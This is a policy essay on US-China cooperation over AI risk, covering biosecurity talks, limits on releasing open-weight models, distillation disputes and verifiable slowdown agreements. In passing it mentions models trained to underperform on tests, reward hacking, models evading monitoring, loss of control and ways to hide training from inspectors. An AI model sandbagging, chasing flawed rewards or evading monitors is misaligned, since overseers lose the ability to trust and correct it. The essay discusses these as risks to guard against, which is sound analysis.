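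The second reason may not last as a technology develops. In the 1990s Chinese weapons scientists reportedly asked for help with similar locks, and the Clinton administration refused, partly because modern locks were so closely tied to warhead design. AI safeguards could become hard to share for the same reason. A filter that sits outside a model and blocks questions about pathogens is fairly easy to explain, but a safeguard that developers train into the model may be impossible to explain fully without discussing how they built the model.

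From the mid-1990s, scientists from the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, also met their counterparts from China's nuclear weapons academy to discuss how to verify arms control agreements and how to guard and account for nuclear material. In 1998 they held a joint demonstration in Beijing. Both countries wanted to keep nuclear material away from thieves and terrorists, so the subject appealed to them for much the same reason that biological security does now.

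The exchanges ended after a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox reported in 1999 that China had stolen American warhead designs and used scientific contacts to collect secrets. That year the US government jailed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos. He spent nine months in solitary confinement, but prosecutors never charged him with spying, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret information. The two governments later resumed joint work on nuclear security and opened a training centre in Beijing in 2016.

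The subject of the exchanges was safe enough, but that didn't protect them once any contact with Chinese scientists had become suspicious. A similar scandal over AI could harm joint research as well as the official talks, because China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, by Bucknall and colleagues' count. Xiao already wants assurances that joining such a discussion won't cause researchers trouble when they travel. A written list of permitted subjects, agreed before the first meeting, would give them some protection, and more if Congress had also seen it.

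### Suspicion of weapons programmes

The United States and China both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned the development and stockpiling of such weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. The US government has long said it can't confirm that China ended an old weapons programme. The Chinese government has repeatedly demanded explanations of American military research, especially at Fort Detrick in Maryland.

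These suspicions limit what the two sides can share about AI, even if they discuss only terrorists, because a test that measures whether a model could help a terrorist also shows whether it could help a state laboratory. In October 2026 the US Treasury proposed broad restrictions on American investment in Chinese biotechnology. National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* reports that they would cover vaccines and automated laboratories as well as dangerous agents.

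The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 makes the subject more sensitive. In September 2025, Trump told the United Nations that the pandemic came from "reckless experiments overseas" (The Washington Times, 2025). Beijing rejects the theory that the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan and has suggested that it may have appeared first in the United States. Chinese officials could therefore interpret an American request to discuss laboratory safety as a request to admit guilt.

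In the same speech, Trump announced an international effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was surprising, because the United States had rejected a draft verification agreement in 2001 and shown little interest in verification since. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) advised the convention's members to use the political opening rather than analyse the details.

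The United States gave few details at the follow-up, a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025 described in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, listed ways AI might help governments fill in the convention's reporting forms, detect outbreaks or screen DNA orders. He returned to verification only at the end and didn't connect it with AI. The United States had submitted no working paper, and its speakers avoided a question about how anyone would show that such a system worked.

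By August 2026 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention had made some progress toward a body to review new science, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). They had five negotiating days left to finish their recommendations, including those on verification, for a conference in 2027. Trump's proposal seems to have contributed little.

Verification would be difficult even with a serious plan. Lewis points out that earlier negotiators considered restrictions on breweries, because brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons. AI could search shipping records or scientific papers for suspicious patterns, but it can't identify what is in a tank that the owner won't let anyone inspect. An agreement on keeping terrorists from getting help doesn't require either government to open its own laboratories, so it would be a mistake to delay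 it until the verification problem is solved.

### "AI safety in parallel"

Parallel action, which Sheehan also calls "AI safety in parallel", involves no bargaining and is meant for governments that distrust each other this much. Sheehan would welcome a binding agreement as a bonus, but he thinks the two countries will make the most important decisions domestically rather than with each other.

The exchange should improve each country's safeguards and let each see what the other is doing, so that neither assumes its rival has abandoned safety in order to win. Sheehan expects American officials to be able to tell from a detailed conversation whether the Chinese side has thought seriously about a risk, though he doesn't expect them to believe a Chinese promise. This seems right, but Beijing would choose whom to send. American officials could have a good discussion with testers from Shanghai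 AI Laboratory and still learn little about how carefully DeepSeek tests its models.

The United States would probably contribute more at first, because it has more experience testing for extreme risks. But Sheehan thinks Washington could learn from China's system for registering and testing models without copying its censorship. That would make the exchange less one-sided and perhaps easier for Chinese officials to defend at home.

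This approach suits biology better than most subjects. Still, better information might persuade Beijing to test open-weight models for biological risks, but not to withhold a popular model that failed. Sheehan accepts that working in parallel might not be enough as the technology develops.

Parallel action also needs capable people on both sides, and Washington has let much of its expertise go. About 30 biosecurity specialists worked in the White House at the end of Biden's term. By August 2026 the White House relied on a handful of people, including a part-time RAND employee and a junior fellow without access to classified information, according to a Washington Post report summarised in UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons*. OpenAI had, however, recently briefed the White House and about six agencies on biological threats. The administration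 could hire more biologists without Beijing's agreement, and it would need them to judge what Chinese testers told it.

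## Limits on releasing and copying powerful models

Washington wants Chinese companies to stop publishing the parameters of dangerous models and to stop distilling American ones. Before the September talks, The Indian Express reported that American officials were worried about a future Chinese model that could hack as well as Claude Mythos, and also wanted to raise distillation. A limit on release is the better subject for a deal because it would protect people in both countries, and outsiders could see a breach at once. Stopping distillation would mainly protect the American lead, and neither side could easily prove what had happened.

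### Why a release is permanent

A company that sells access to a closed model keeps the model on servers it controls, so it can watch for suspicious requests, block an account or fix a weak safeguard overnight. It can do none of this once people have downloaded an open-weight model, and taking the files off a website doesn't delete their copies.

Users can also remove the safeguards. Developers of closed models run filters as separate programs, which someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out. The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is part of its parameters, but a little extra training on examples of compliance can undo it. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Moonshot's Kimi K3 hardly needs this retraining, because its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking when British and American government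 testers examined it, according to TechInformed.

K3 did poorly on the hardest attacks. The testers gave it 41 tasks involving flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome, and it never ran code of its own choosing. The strongest models did so in 20 of the tasks on average. But the gap is closing. Britain's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, and warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", The Decoder reported.

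The size of these models offers some protection. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, so a user needs about ten of Nvidia's H200 chips just to hold the model in memory. This rules out most amateurs, but a ransomware gang could rent the chips.

### What open release is worth to China

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls openness China's "secret sauce". Chinese companies gave up revenue by publishing their models, but gained trust and users around the world. About 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, are now based on Chinese ones, according to the Trivium China Podcast. American businesses, including Airbnb and DoorDash, also use Chinese models, according to MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026). It cites an estimate that Chinese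 open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

Companies can publish a model and still make money from it. Kyle Chan pointed out in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and access to K3 after other companies begin hosting it. A limit on release would therefore leave Moonshot with a product to sell, but Moonshot would lose the free publicity, which probably matters more to a young company than to Google.

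Chinese state media tend to describe American safety proposals as protection for American companies. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, China Daily wrote that one aim was "to blunt China's AI advance", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

### Beijing's two conditions

Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account affiliated with the broadcaster CCTV, posted the broadcaster's terms for the September talks on 30 August 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) says the account often signals official thinking. The first condition was that the two sides jointly separate real security threats from technological competition. The second was that rules bind American companies too, with investigations, outside audits, and a requirement that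 companies disclose how their "identification mechanisms" work.

The phrase "identification mechanisms" probably refers to an accusation by China's industry ministry that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, sent users' locations and identities to remote servers without their consent. If so, part of the second condition has little to do with dangerous models, and even the strictest American testing rules wouldn't satisfy it.

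The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has already met most of the second condition, citing the Illinois audits and state investigations of OpenAI. That seems generous while the federal testing framework remains secret. The condition could also be awkward for Beijing. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed for The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, says that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that current rules give independent evaluators no continuing role inside laboratories. If audits became the common standard, Moonshot and DeepSeek would also have to admit outside auditors.

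The first condition is more useful because it distinguishes between Washington's two requests. A model that can break into hospital computer systems is a security threat whoever made it, while distillation looks much more like competition.

### Did Moonshot copy Claude?

In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fake accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. (The Indian Express dated his accusation to June.) Kratsios also said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection.

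Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers objected to the lack of evidence. Scott Bessent said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, but he gave no details. The best public evidence came from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He analysed K3's answers statistically and found that the model called itself Claude in a significant share of them, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

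This suggests that K3 learned from text that Claude had written. Claude's answers are all over the internet, so this evidence doesn't show that Moonshot collected the text through fake accounts. It also doesn't show that the text came from Fable in particular. The timing counts against Fable as the main source, since Washington had lifted its ban on Fable only 16 days before K3's launch. Earlier Claude models, the subject of Anthropic's February complaint, had been available for much longer.

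Moonshot had not publicly answered the accusation by the next day (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). Beijing had earlier called such claims groundless. When Bessent threatened sanctions, China's Commerce Ministry promised "all necessary measures", The Next Web reported. The Trivium podcast describes a newer Chinese argument, that banning distillation is itself an unfair trade practice. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency jointly warned of "aggressive, malicious" Chinese distillation (The Korea Times, 2026, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*).

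Distillation affects safety because it shortens the time between a new ability appearing in a closed American model and anyone being able to download something similar. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would be about twice as far behind if they couldn't learn from American work, which would give everyone more time to fix their software. But Beijing would want enormous concessions in return for letting its companies fall that far behind.

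A promise would also be hard to enforce. As with the 2015 agreement on commercial hacking, a government could blame contractors, and investigators would have to show where a company's training data came from. American companies can do a lot to prevent copying without Beijing's help by checking who their customers are and blocking suspicious accounts. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have shared information about copying attempts since April. It therefore seems better to leave distillation out of a safety deal.

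### What Washington decided at home

The US government has considered restricting Chinese open-weight models but has so far decided not to. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved trade restrictions on DeepSeek and many other firms, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. After K3 came out, officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the makers of Chinese open models. They backed off after the technology industry objected, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that the White House told American companies on 4 August about the exemption for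 open-weight models in its testing framework.

American companies had a lot of money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell closed models and face cheaper Chinese competitors, reportedly lobbied for restrictions, although OpenAI also signed an open letter against regulating open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that restrictions would secure the two companies' market position. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power. Beijing therefore has some basis for suspecting commercial motives, even if the danger is real.

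These decisions weaken Washington's position. Beijing can ask why it should stop Moonshot from publishing models that American companies are free to use. Threats of sanctions, which helped produce the 2015 promise, are also less believable now that the administration has twice backed down.

### The case for open models

Open models also help defenders. Moonshot argues that they let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. A hospital can run such a model inside its own network, without sending its code to a foreign company or asking Anthropic for permission. Outside researchers can also study how an open model works, which they can't do with a closed one.

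How much this helps depends on how fast defenders can fix flaws. A large bank may fix one within days, but a small hospital may wait months for a supplier to do it, and attackers can use the same model in the meantime. The argument is therefore stronger against a permanent ban than against a delay. If a company held back a model's parameters for six months, owners of important systems could use closed models to find and fix flaws first, and the public would still get the open model.

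### Moonshot's cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 24 October 2026 Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed hacking material from the model's training. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%. A similar version without the cuts scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The Next Web reported that the previous model scored 33%. The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the possible gain (9.5 of 57.5 points), and the model Moonshot published was still far better at hacking than the previous one.

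This kind of safeguard is harder to undo than a refusal because the model never acquired the knowledge. Someone with enough hacking material could train the model on it, but that takes more data and skill than removing a refusal. The score of 81% also shows how much hacking ability comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot kept.

The cut is a costly signal, but a weak one. Moonshot made its model less useful to security firms and said publicly that it could have sold a stronger one, which companies seldom do. But it had other reasons to look responsible. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reports that the company may list its shares in Hong Kong early in 2027, after raising money at a valuation of about $50 billion. American sanctions could disrupt the listing. China had also proposed export controls on some hacking technology a week before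 the launch. Moonshot must have filtered the data before then, though it may have known the rules were coming.

The episode is evidence that a leading Chinese company thinks a reputation for dangerous models would hurt its business. It is much weaker evidence of what the Chinese government would sacrifice. Withholding the parameters would have been a stronger signal, but Moonshot published them on 4 November. Moonshot says only that it aims to avoid open releases that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If the frontier includes closed American models, a company several months behind them will rarely have to withhold anything.

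### China's own threshold

On 16 October, China proposed requiring a licence to export the core technology of some large models. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the requirement would apply to models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. The Commerce Ministry cited the danger that non-state actors could attack critical infrastructure, which supports Julian Gewirtz's view that Beijing takes such threats seriously.

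But etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術* (2026) reported that the ministry also said it would approve open-source releases almost automatically. Moonshot might therefore find it harder to license a covered model's parameters to one foreign bank than to release them to everybody. MacCarthy wrote in July that China was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed, but this draft does not keep them closed.

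The draft would nevertheless give Beijing much of the administrative system it needs for a deal. If officials already had to license exports of large models, they could replace automatic approval with a safety review for the few models that failed a test. Public comment closed on 15 November, and the scope of the rules was still unsettled five days later, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

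### A possible exchange

The two governments could agree to bar companies in both countries from publishing, for a fixed period, the parameters of any model above a certain level of hacking or biological ability. This would restrict Chinese companies more, since most American frontier models are already closed. Beijing would therefore want something more in return, such as published American rules, outside audits or access to American models.

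The value of the rule to the United States depends on what everyone else does. Let $m$ be the harm per month that an open model would do to the United States, and let $g$ be the number of months before someone else publishes an equally capable one. Withholding the Chinese model is worth $m \cdot g$ to the United States. If China would lose 6 by withholding it, a deal is possible only when

$$m \cdot g \ge 6$$

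With $m$ at 1.5, $g$ has to be at least four months. If a French or American company publishes something similar after two months, Washington gets only 3 from the rule and Moonshot loses customers for very little. The rule would therefore have to bind American companies from the start and other countries' companies fairly soon.

**Definition.** Size is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. The two versions of K3.1 Pro were similar models, yet one was better at hacking. A ranking is no better, because it only compares models with each other and some will always be at the top, however harmless or dangerous they are. A test of specific abilities would fit Beijing's first condition best. The limit might be ten successes on the 41 browser tasks. K3 would fall within that limit, but the strongest models would not. Testers should first give the model extra training in hacking, as an attacker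 would, so that a company couldn't pass the test by training its model to refuse or underperform.

Each government could test its own companies' models before release, which would avoid giving Washington a veto over Chinese products. Once a company had published a model, the other government could download it and repeat the test. This makes a limit on releases easier to check than most other safety measures, but the second test comes too late to prevent the harm. A company could also leak a model and call it theft. Meta meant its first Llama model only for approved researchers in 2023, but it leaked within about a week. Each government should therefore have to answer for any release by its companies, whether intended or not.

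**Enforcement.** MacCarthy would bar cloud companies and websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face from hosting foreign open models that had not passed American safety tests. This would hurt a developer that released an untested model, because its business customers mostly use such services. It would do less to stop criminals, who can share the files directly. The better deterrent is the loss of what the other side provides in return. New models come out every few months, so a government that allowed one forbidden release would lose those benefits before the next.

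If releases were limited, Moonshot would lose publicity, while Anthropic and OpenAI would lose very little and might gain customers. American companies that build or host open models would object, as they did in July, and the administration now wants American open models to compete with Chinese ones. All of these companies would find a short delay easier to accept than a ban. Beijing could compel its companies to wait, but Washington would probably need a new law, because its testing framework is voluntary.

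### Access to American models as payment

Washington would give up little by agreeing to published rules and outside audits, but these may not be enough to persuade Beijing to limit model releases. Access to the strongest American models would be worth more to Beijing. Deccan Chronicle reported that Chinese officials fear Anthropic's Mythos model as a weapon and question why the company won't let China use it for normal purposes.

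Ordinary accounts would be a bad way to provide this access. Chinese companies could use the model's answers to train their own models (distillation), and hackers could use the model to attack American networks. Chinese authorities have also told users to uninstall Anthropic's products, so Beijing might not trust the offer. Anthropic, which blocks Chinese-controlled companies, would also have to agree.

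A safer offer would be to let Chinese banks and power companies bring their software to a supervised site in a third country, such as Singapore. American staff would run the model there and hand over only a list of flaws and suggested repairs. The Chinese side would have to show Americans its code, and would probably refuse to do so for the most sensitive systems. But a few thousand short reports would be much less useful for distillation than the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic says Moonshot collected.

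## An agreement to slow down together

An agreement to slow down would limit the building of stronger models, whereas a limit on publishing models would still let companies build them and use them in-house. Inspectors could already count chips and watch large data centres, but the methods for checking what a rival's chips are doing are still weak. Even with better inspections, the two governments would have to agree on how much of the American lead should survive the slowdown.

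### What people have proposed

The mildest proposal is to prepare now for a possible slowdown later. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The number of signers soon passed 1,300, and SmarterX lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them.

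Their statement refers to "pacing" AI, which is different from pausing it. Daniel Eth, whom thezvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not strapping a rocket to the car. The rocket stands for an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and each model helps build a better one sooner.

The Center for American Progress drew up five steps for the September talks:

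1. a channel for urgent warnings about AI
2. a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down
3. a working group, with a date for its next meeting, to compare how each country tests and restricts its models
4. a joint declaration that research on keeping AI under control should be public
5. a statement by the two presidents on the danger of losing control.

The September summit created the channel and set a month for further talks, but it didn't produce a public definition of a threat. None of the five steps would slow AI development. Agreeing on the definition would probably do the most to prepare for a slowdown, because without one the two sides could argue about whether a danger was real while it grew.

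OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further on 30 November, proposing that companies limit how far AI may exceed human abilities and raise the limits as safeguards improve, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that developers would pass the first limit only once they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Pachocki had explained the urgency eight days earlier, saying he expects that AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027 and that capabilities could then outpace monitoring, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

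All three would track progress partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text (lower is better). A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with figures reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text almost equally well, scoring about 0.904 and 0.902 on a measure closely related to perplexity, where lower is better. But o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index of overall capability and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either (0.876) and scored 137 on the capability index. A limit of 0.89 on the text-prediction measure would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

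The difference comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes. This training happens after the model has learned to predict text, so perplexity doesn't measure its effects. Kaplan warned that a limit on perplexity alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, and that flawed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He would rather place outside auditors in companies, make developers wait before they use a new model to build its successor, and test finished models, including their ability to evade monitoring.

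Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against using perplexity as the only limit. Perplexity would also be an awkward basis for a treaty because scores depend on which text a company uses and how it splits that text up, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Kaplan's alternatives measure the danger more directly, but Chinese auditors would need much more access to American companies to check them.

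The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, wants to stop the advance altogether. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a treaty that the United States and China would lead:

- **Training.** The treaty bans any training run above $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ need approval and monitoring.
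- **Chips.** Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.
- **Research.** Governments ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify.
- **Enforcement.** Members start with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and may go on to disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train. The ban would start a hundred times lower, so it would probably stop nearly all new frontier models. People could keep using existing models. The restrictions would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

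The other detailed plan would slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. It is "Plan A" in *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *AI 2040* recommends this plan but doesn't predict it. In Kimmel's summary, the two countries would declare all their computing power and pause training by 2029. Training would then resume under joint inspection, and companies would publish their research methods but not their models' parameters. In the mid-2030s, progress would stop at the level of top human experts, so that models at that level could help make stronger ones safe.

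The scenario's writers chose a decade partly because they doubt that a treaty would last much longer. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, notes that the START nuclear treaties held for a few decades and the 2015 agreement with Iran for barely two years. Chips and training methods also keep improving, so a dangerous model will eventually need so few chips that nobody could find them. Both points are reasons against a halt that might have to last for decades, but they matter less to someone who thinks, as Scher and colleagues do, that 2040 would probably still be too early to build superintelligence.

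### When restraint pays

Two rivals can both prefer restraint to a race and still end up racing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described AI companies in this position, where none of them can slow down alone without losing ground to the others. A national law could solve the problem for American companies, but no higher authority can enforce an agreement between the US and China, so the agreement itself has to make restraint worthwhile for both.

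Suppose each country decides every year whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single year, a country does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race, and each gets 1 point instead of the 3 it would have gotten if both had held back.

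Repetition can change this, because a country that cheats this year may face a race next year. Let $w$ be the weight a government gives to next year compared with this one. It falls if leaders are impatient or expect the agreement to collapse anyway. Holding back for ever is worth $3/(1-w)$. Cheating brings 5 in the first year and 1 in every later year, which is worth $5 + w/(1-w)$. Holding back is at least as good when

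$$w \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5$$

If cheating goes undetected for three years, the cheater receives a payoff of 5 in each of those years before the race begins. Restraint is then the better choice only if $w^3 \ge 0.5$, so $w$ must be at least about 0.79.

According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Plan A gives its agreement a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6% a year. If leaders cared as much about later years as about the present one, $w$ would be about 0.94, and restraint would hold even if cheating went undetected for ten years.

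But this result assumes that the cheat's advantage ends once the other side responds. With AI, one successful cheat might win for good. Let $p$ be the probability that a single year of cheating brings a permanent lead, worth 5 every year from then on. Holding back pays only when

$$w(1-p) \ge 0.5$$

With $w$ at 0.94, $p can be no higher than about 47%. If $p$ is above 50%, no amount of patience is enough. Each government also has to guess what the other believes about $p$, since a country that expects its rival to cheat has a reason to cheat first.

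Plan A could increase $p$ over time, because it slows software but lets companies keep adding chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* uses the project's own estimates. The world would have about 100 times as much AI computing power in 2033 as in 2030, and each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033. Inspectors who needed a few days to notice it might be too late.

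Forethought leans towards freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. The drawback is that better software, unlike chips, can leak to a secret project. Both approaches have a serious weakness, but starting with a limit on chips seems more prudent because it is easier to add chips later than to persuade anyone to destroy them.

The calculation changes if both governments fear an uncontrolled system more than defeat. Suppose a race carries a 10% chance of a loss of control that would lower each country's payoff by 30, whichever of them caused it. If either country races, both can then expect to lose 3. A country that races alone now gets 2 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint, so neither country wants to break the agreement first.

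Each country would still join a race that the other had started, because its payoff would be −2 from racing and −3 from holding back. Each government therefore needs reassurance that the other is holding back, which inspections would provide. If a second racer doubled the danger to 20%, the payoff from joining would be −5, and a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

An agreement to slow down will work only if both governments believe in the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and think time is on their side. In some of the about 100 AI war games his team has run, the United States and China agreed to shut down their data centres, but usually only after an AI had gone out of control.

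### Counting chips and watching data centres

Verification would start with the chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and location of computing power among what governments can verify now or soon.

Existing chips are harder to find. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that sales records and the size of most data centres would reveal 98.5% of them. That looks optimistic for China, which has many smuggled chips. Kokotajlo worries that the Chinese government may not know where these chips are, and so couldn't prove its good faith even if it wanted to. He would either enforce the export controls properly or repeal them, because badly enforced controls encourage smuggling.

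Inspecting declared sites needs no new technology. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure no chips are removed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes satellite images as an independent check on what companies disclose. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres, so inspectors could ignore laptops and small firms.

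The obstacle to inspections, as Friedman points out, is that each side would have to trust the other not to use them for spying. A trial at one ordinary data centre in each country would reduce that worry because it would reveal little sensitive information. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, suggest the Cold War's Joint Verification Experiment as a model. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which let both governments try out the equipment before relying on it.

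### Checking what the chips are doing

A camera can show that a chip is still in its rack, but not whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a more powerful model. Most prototypes for distinguishing these uses limit the connections between servers, because chips training a model together exchange enormous updates, while chips used to answer questions mostly send text.

This would probably fail against a determined cheat. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* explains that reinforcement learning needs little communication between chips, because most of the work is letting a model attempt tasks and scoring the results. A company could run the attempts and scoring on the 95% of its chips that inspectors were watching, where they would look like ordinary use, and update the model on a hidden 5%. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the progress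 in Kaplan's figures, so it is no longer enough to police only the easiest part of training to monitor.

A more thorough design, described in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, would check samples of the work. Devices on the network cables record the traffic, and the company commits to its own records so that it can't change them later. Inspectors pick some records at random and repeat the computation on isolated machines. If they repeat one output in every 1,000, a company that fakes 5,000 outputs has less than a 1% chance of going undetected.

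The machines need the model to repeat a computation, and the model's owner will fear that a rival could steal it. Cryptographic proofs could show that a computation was done as reported without revealing the model, but the same design includes them only as an option "if and when they mature".

Astral Codex Ten expects the technology to be ready one or two years after serious work on it starts. The initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars, according to 80,000 Hours, and would add 1% or less to the price of each new data centre. Friedman notes that, by the project's own assessment, much of the core work has not started or is behind schedule. The employees' letter asks Washington to support this missing research, which the government could pay for without waiting for Beijing.

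Even a real slowdown will do little to convince a rival if outsiders can't check it. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next large training run from November to January, and that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build the next. He also asked Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the new one. A Chinese official could raise the same objection.

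### Looking for secret sites

A hidden data centre needs chips, a lot of electricity and skilled people, any of which could reveal it. Scher and colleagues would combine records of chip sales with monitoring of power use, surprise inspections, spying and rewards for whistleblowers. They would also interview researchers, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

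Nobody expects to find every hidden chip or project. Plan A imagines a secret Chinese project beneath a hydroelectric power station, running on smuggled chips. It calculates that a project with the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo adds that if such a small project could build superintelligence in two years, the declared projects, with far more chips, could do it in months. This helps only if someone discovers the secret project in time for the declared projects to restart.

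The estimate also depends on how efficiently researchers learn to train models. Under Plan A, published methods are available to everyone, including the people running the secret project under the power station. Scher and colleagues would ban the research instead, but ideas are much harder to police than chips, and American courts might not let the government stop scientists from publishing mathematics.

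### How much of the lead would survive

Washington fears that it would lose its lead in a slowdown, and Beijing fears that it would be stuck in second place. Both fears are reasonable, but they apply to different kinds of agreement, because no single agreement could have both effects.

Say American companies are eight months ahead. If both countries stop on the same day, the lead stays at eight months. If both accept the same ceiling and American companies have already reached it, Chinese companies catch up in eight months at their usual speed. A deal could also narrow the lead without closing it. For example, American companies could work at half speed for eight months while Chinese companies continued at full speed, which would cut the lead to four months. Both would then work at half speed.

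The treaty from Scher and colleagues comes close to having both countries stop on the same day, so it suits the United States better. OpenAI's common limits would bind the leading companies first and let the others catch up. Plan A also lets China catch up in research, because American companies would publish their methods.

Bessent objects that China won't pause. That is a reason for the United States not to pause alone, and Scher and colleagues think that if it did, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. But the objection has little bearing on an agreement under which both countries would pause, and there is no public sign that Washington has asked Beijing for one.

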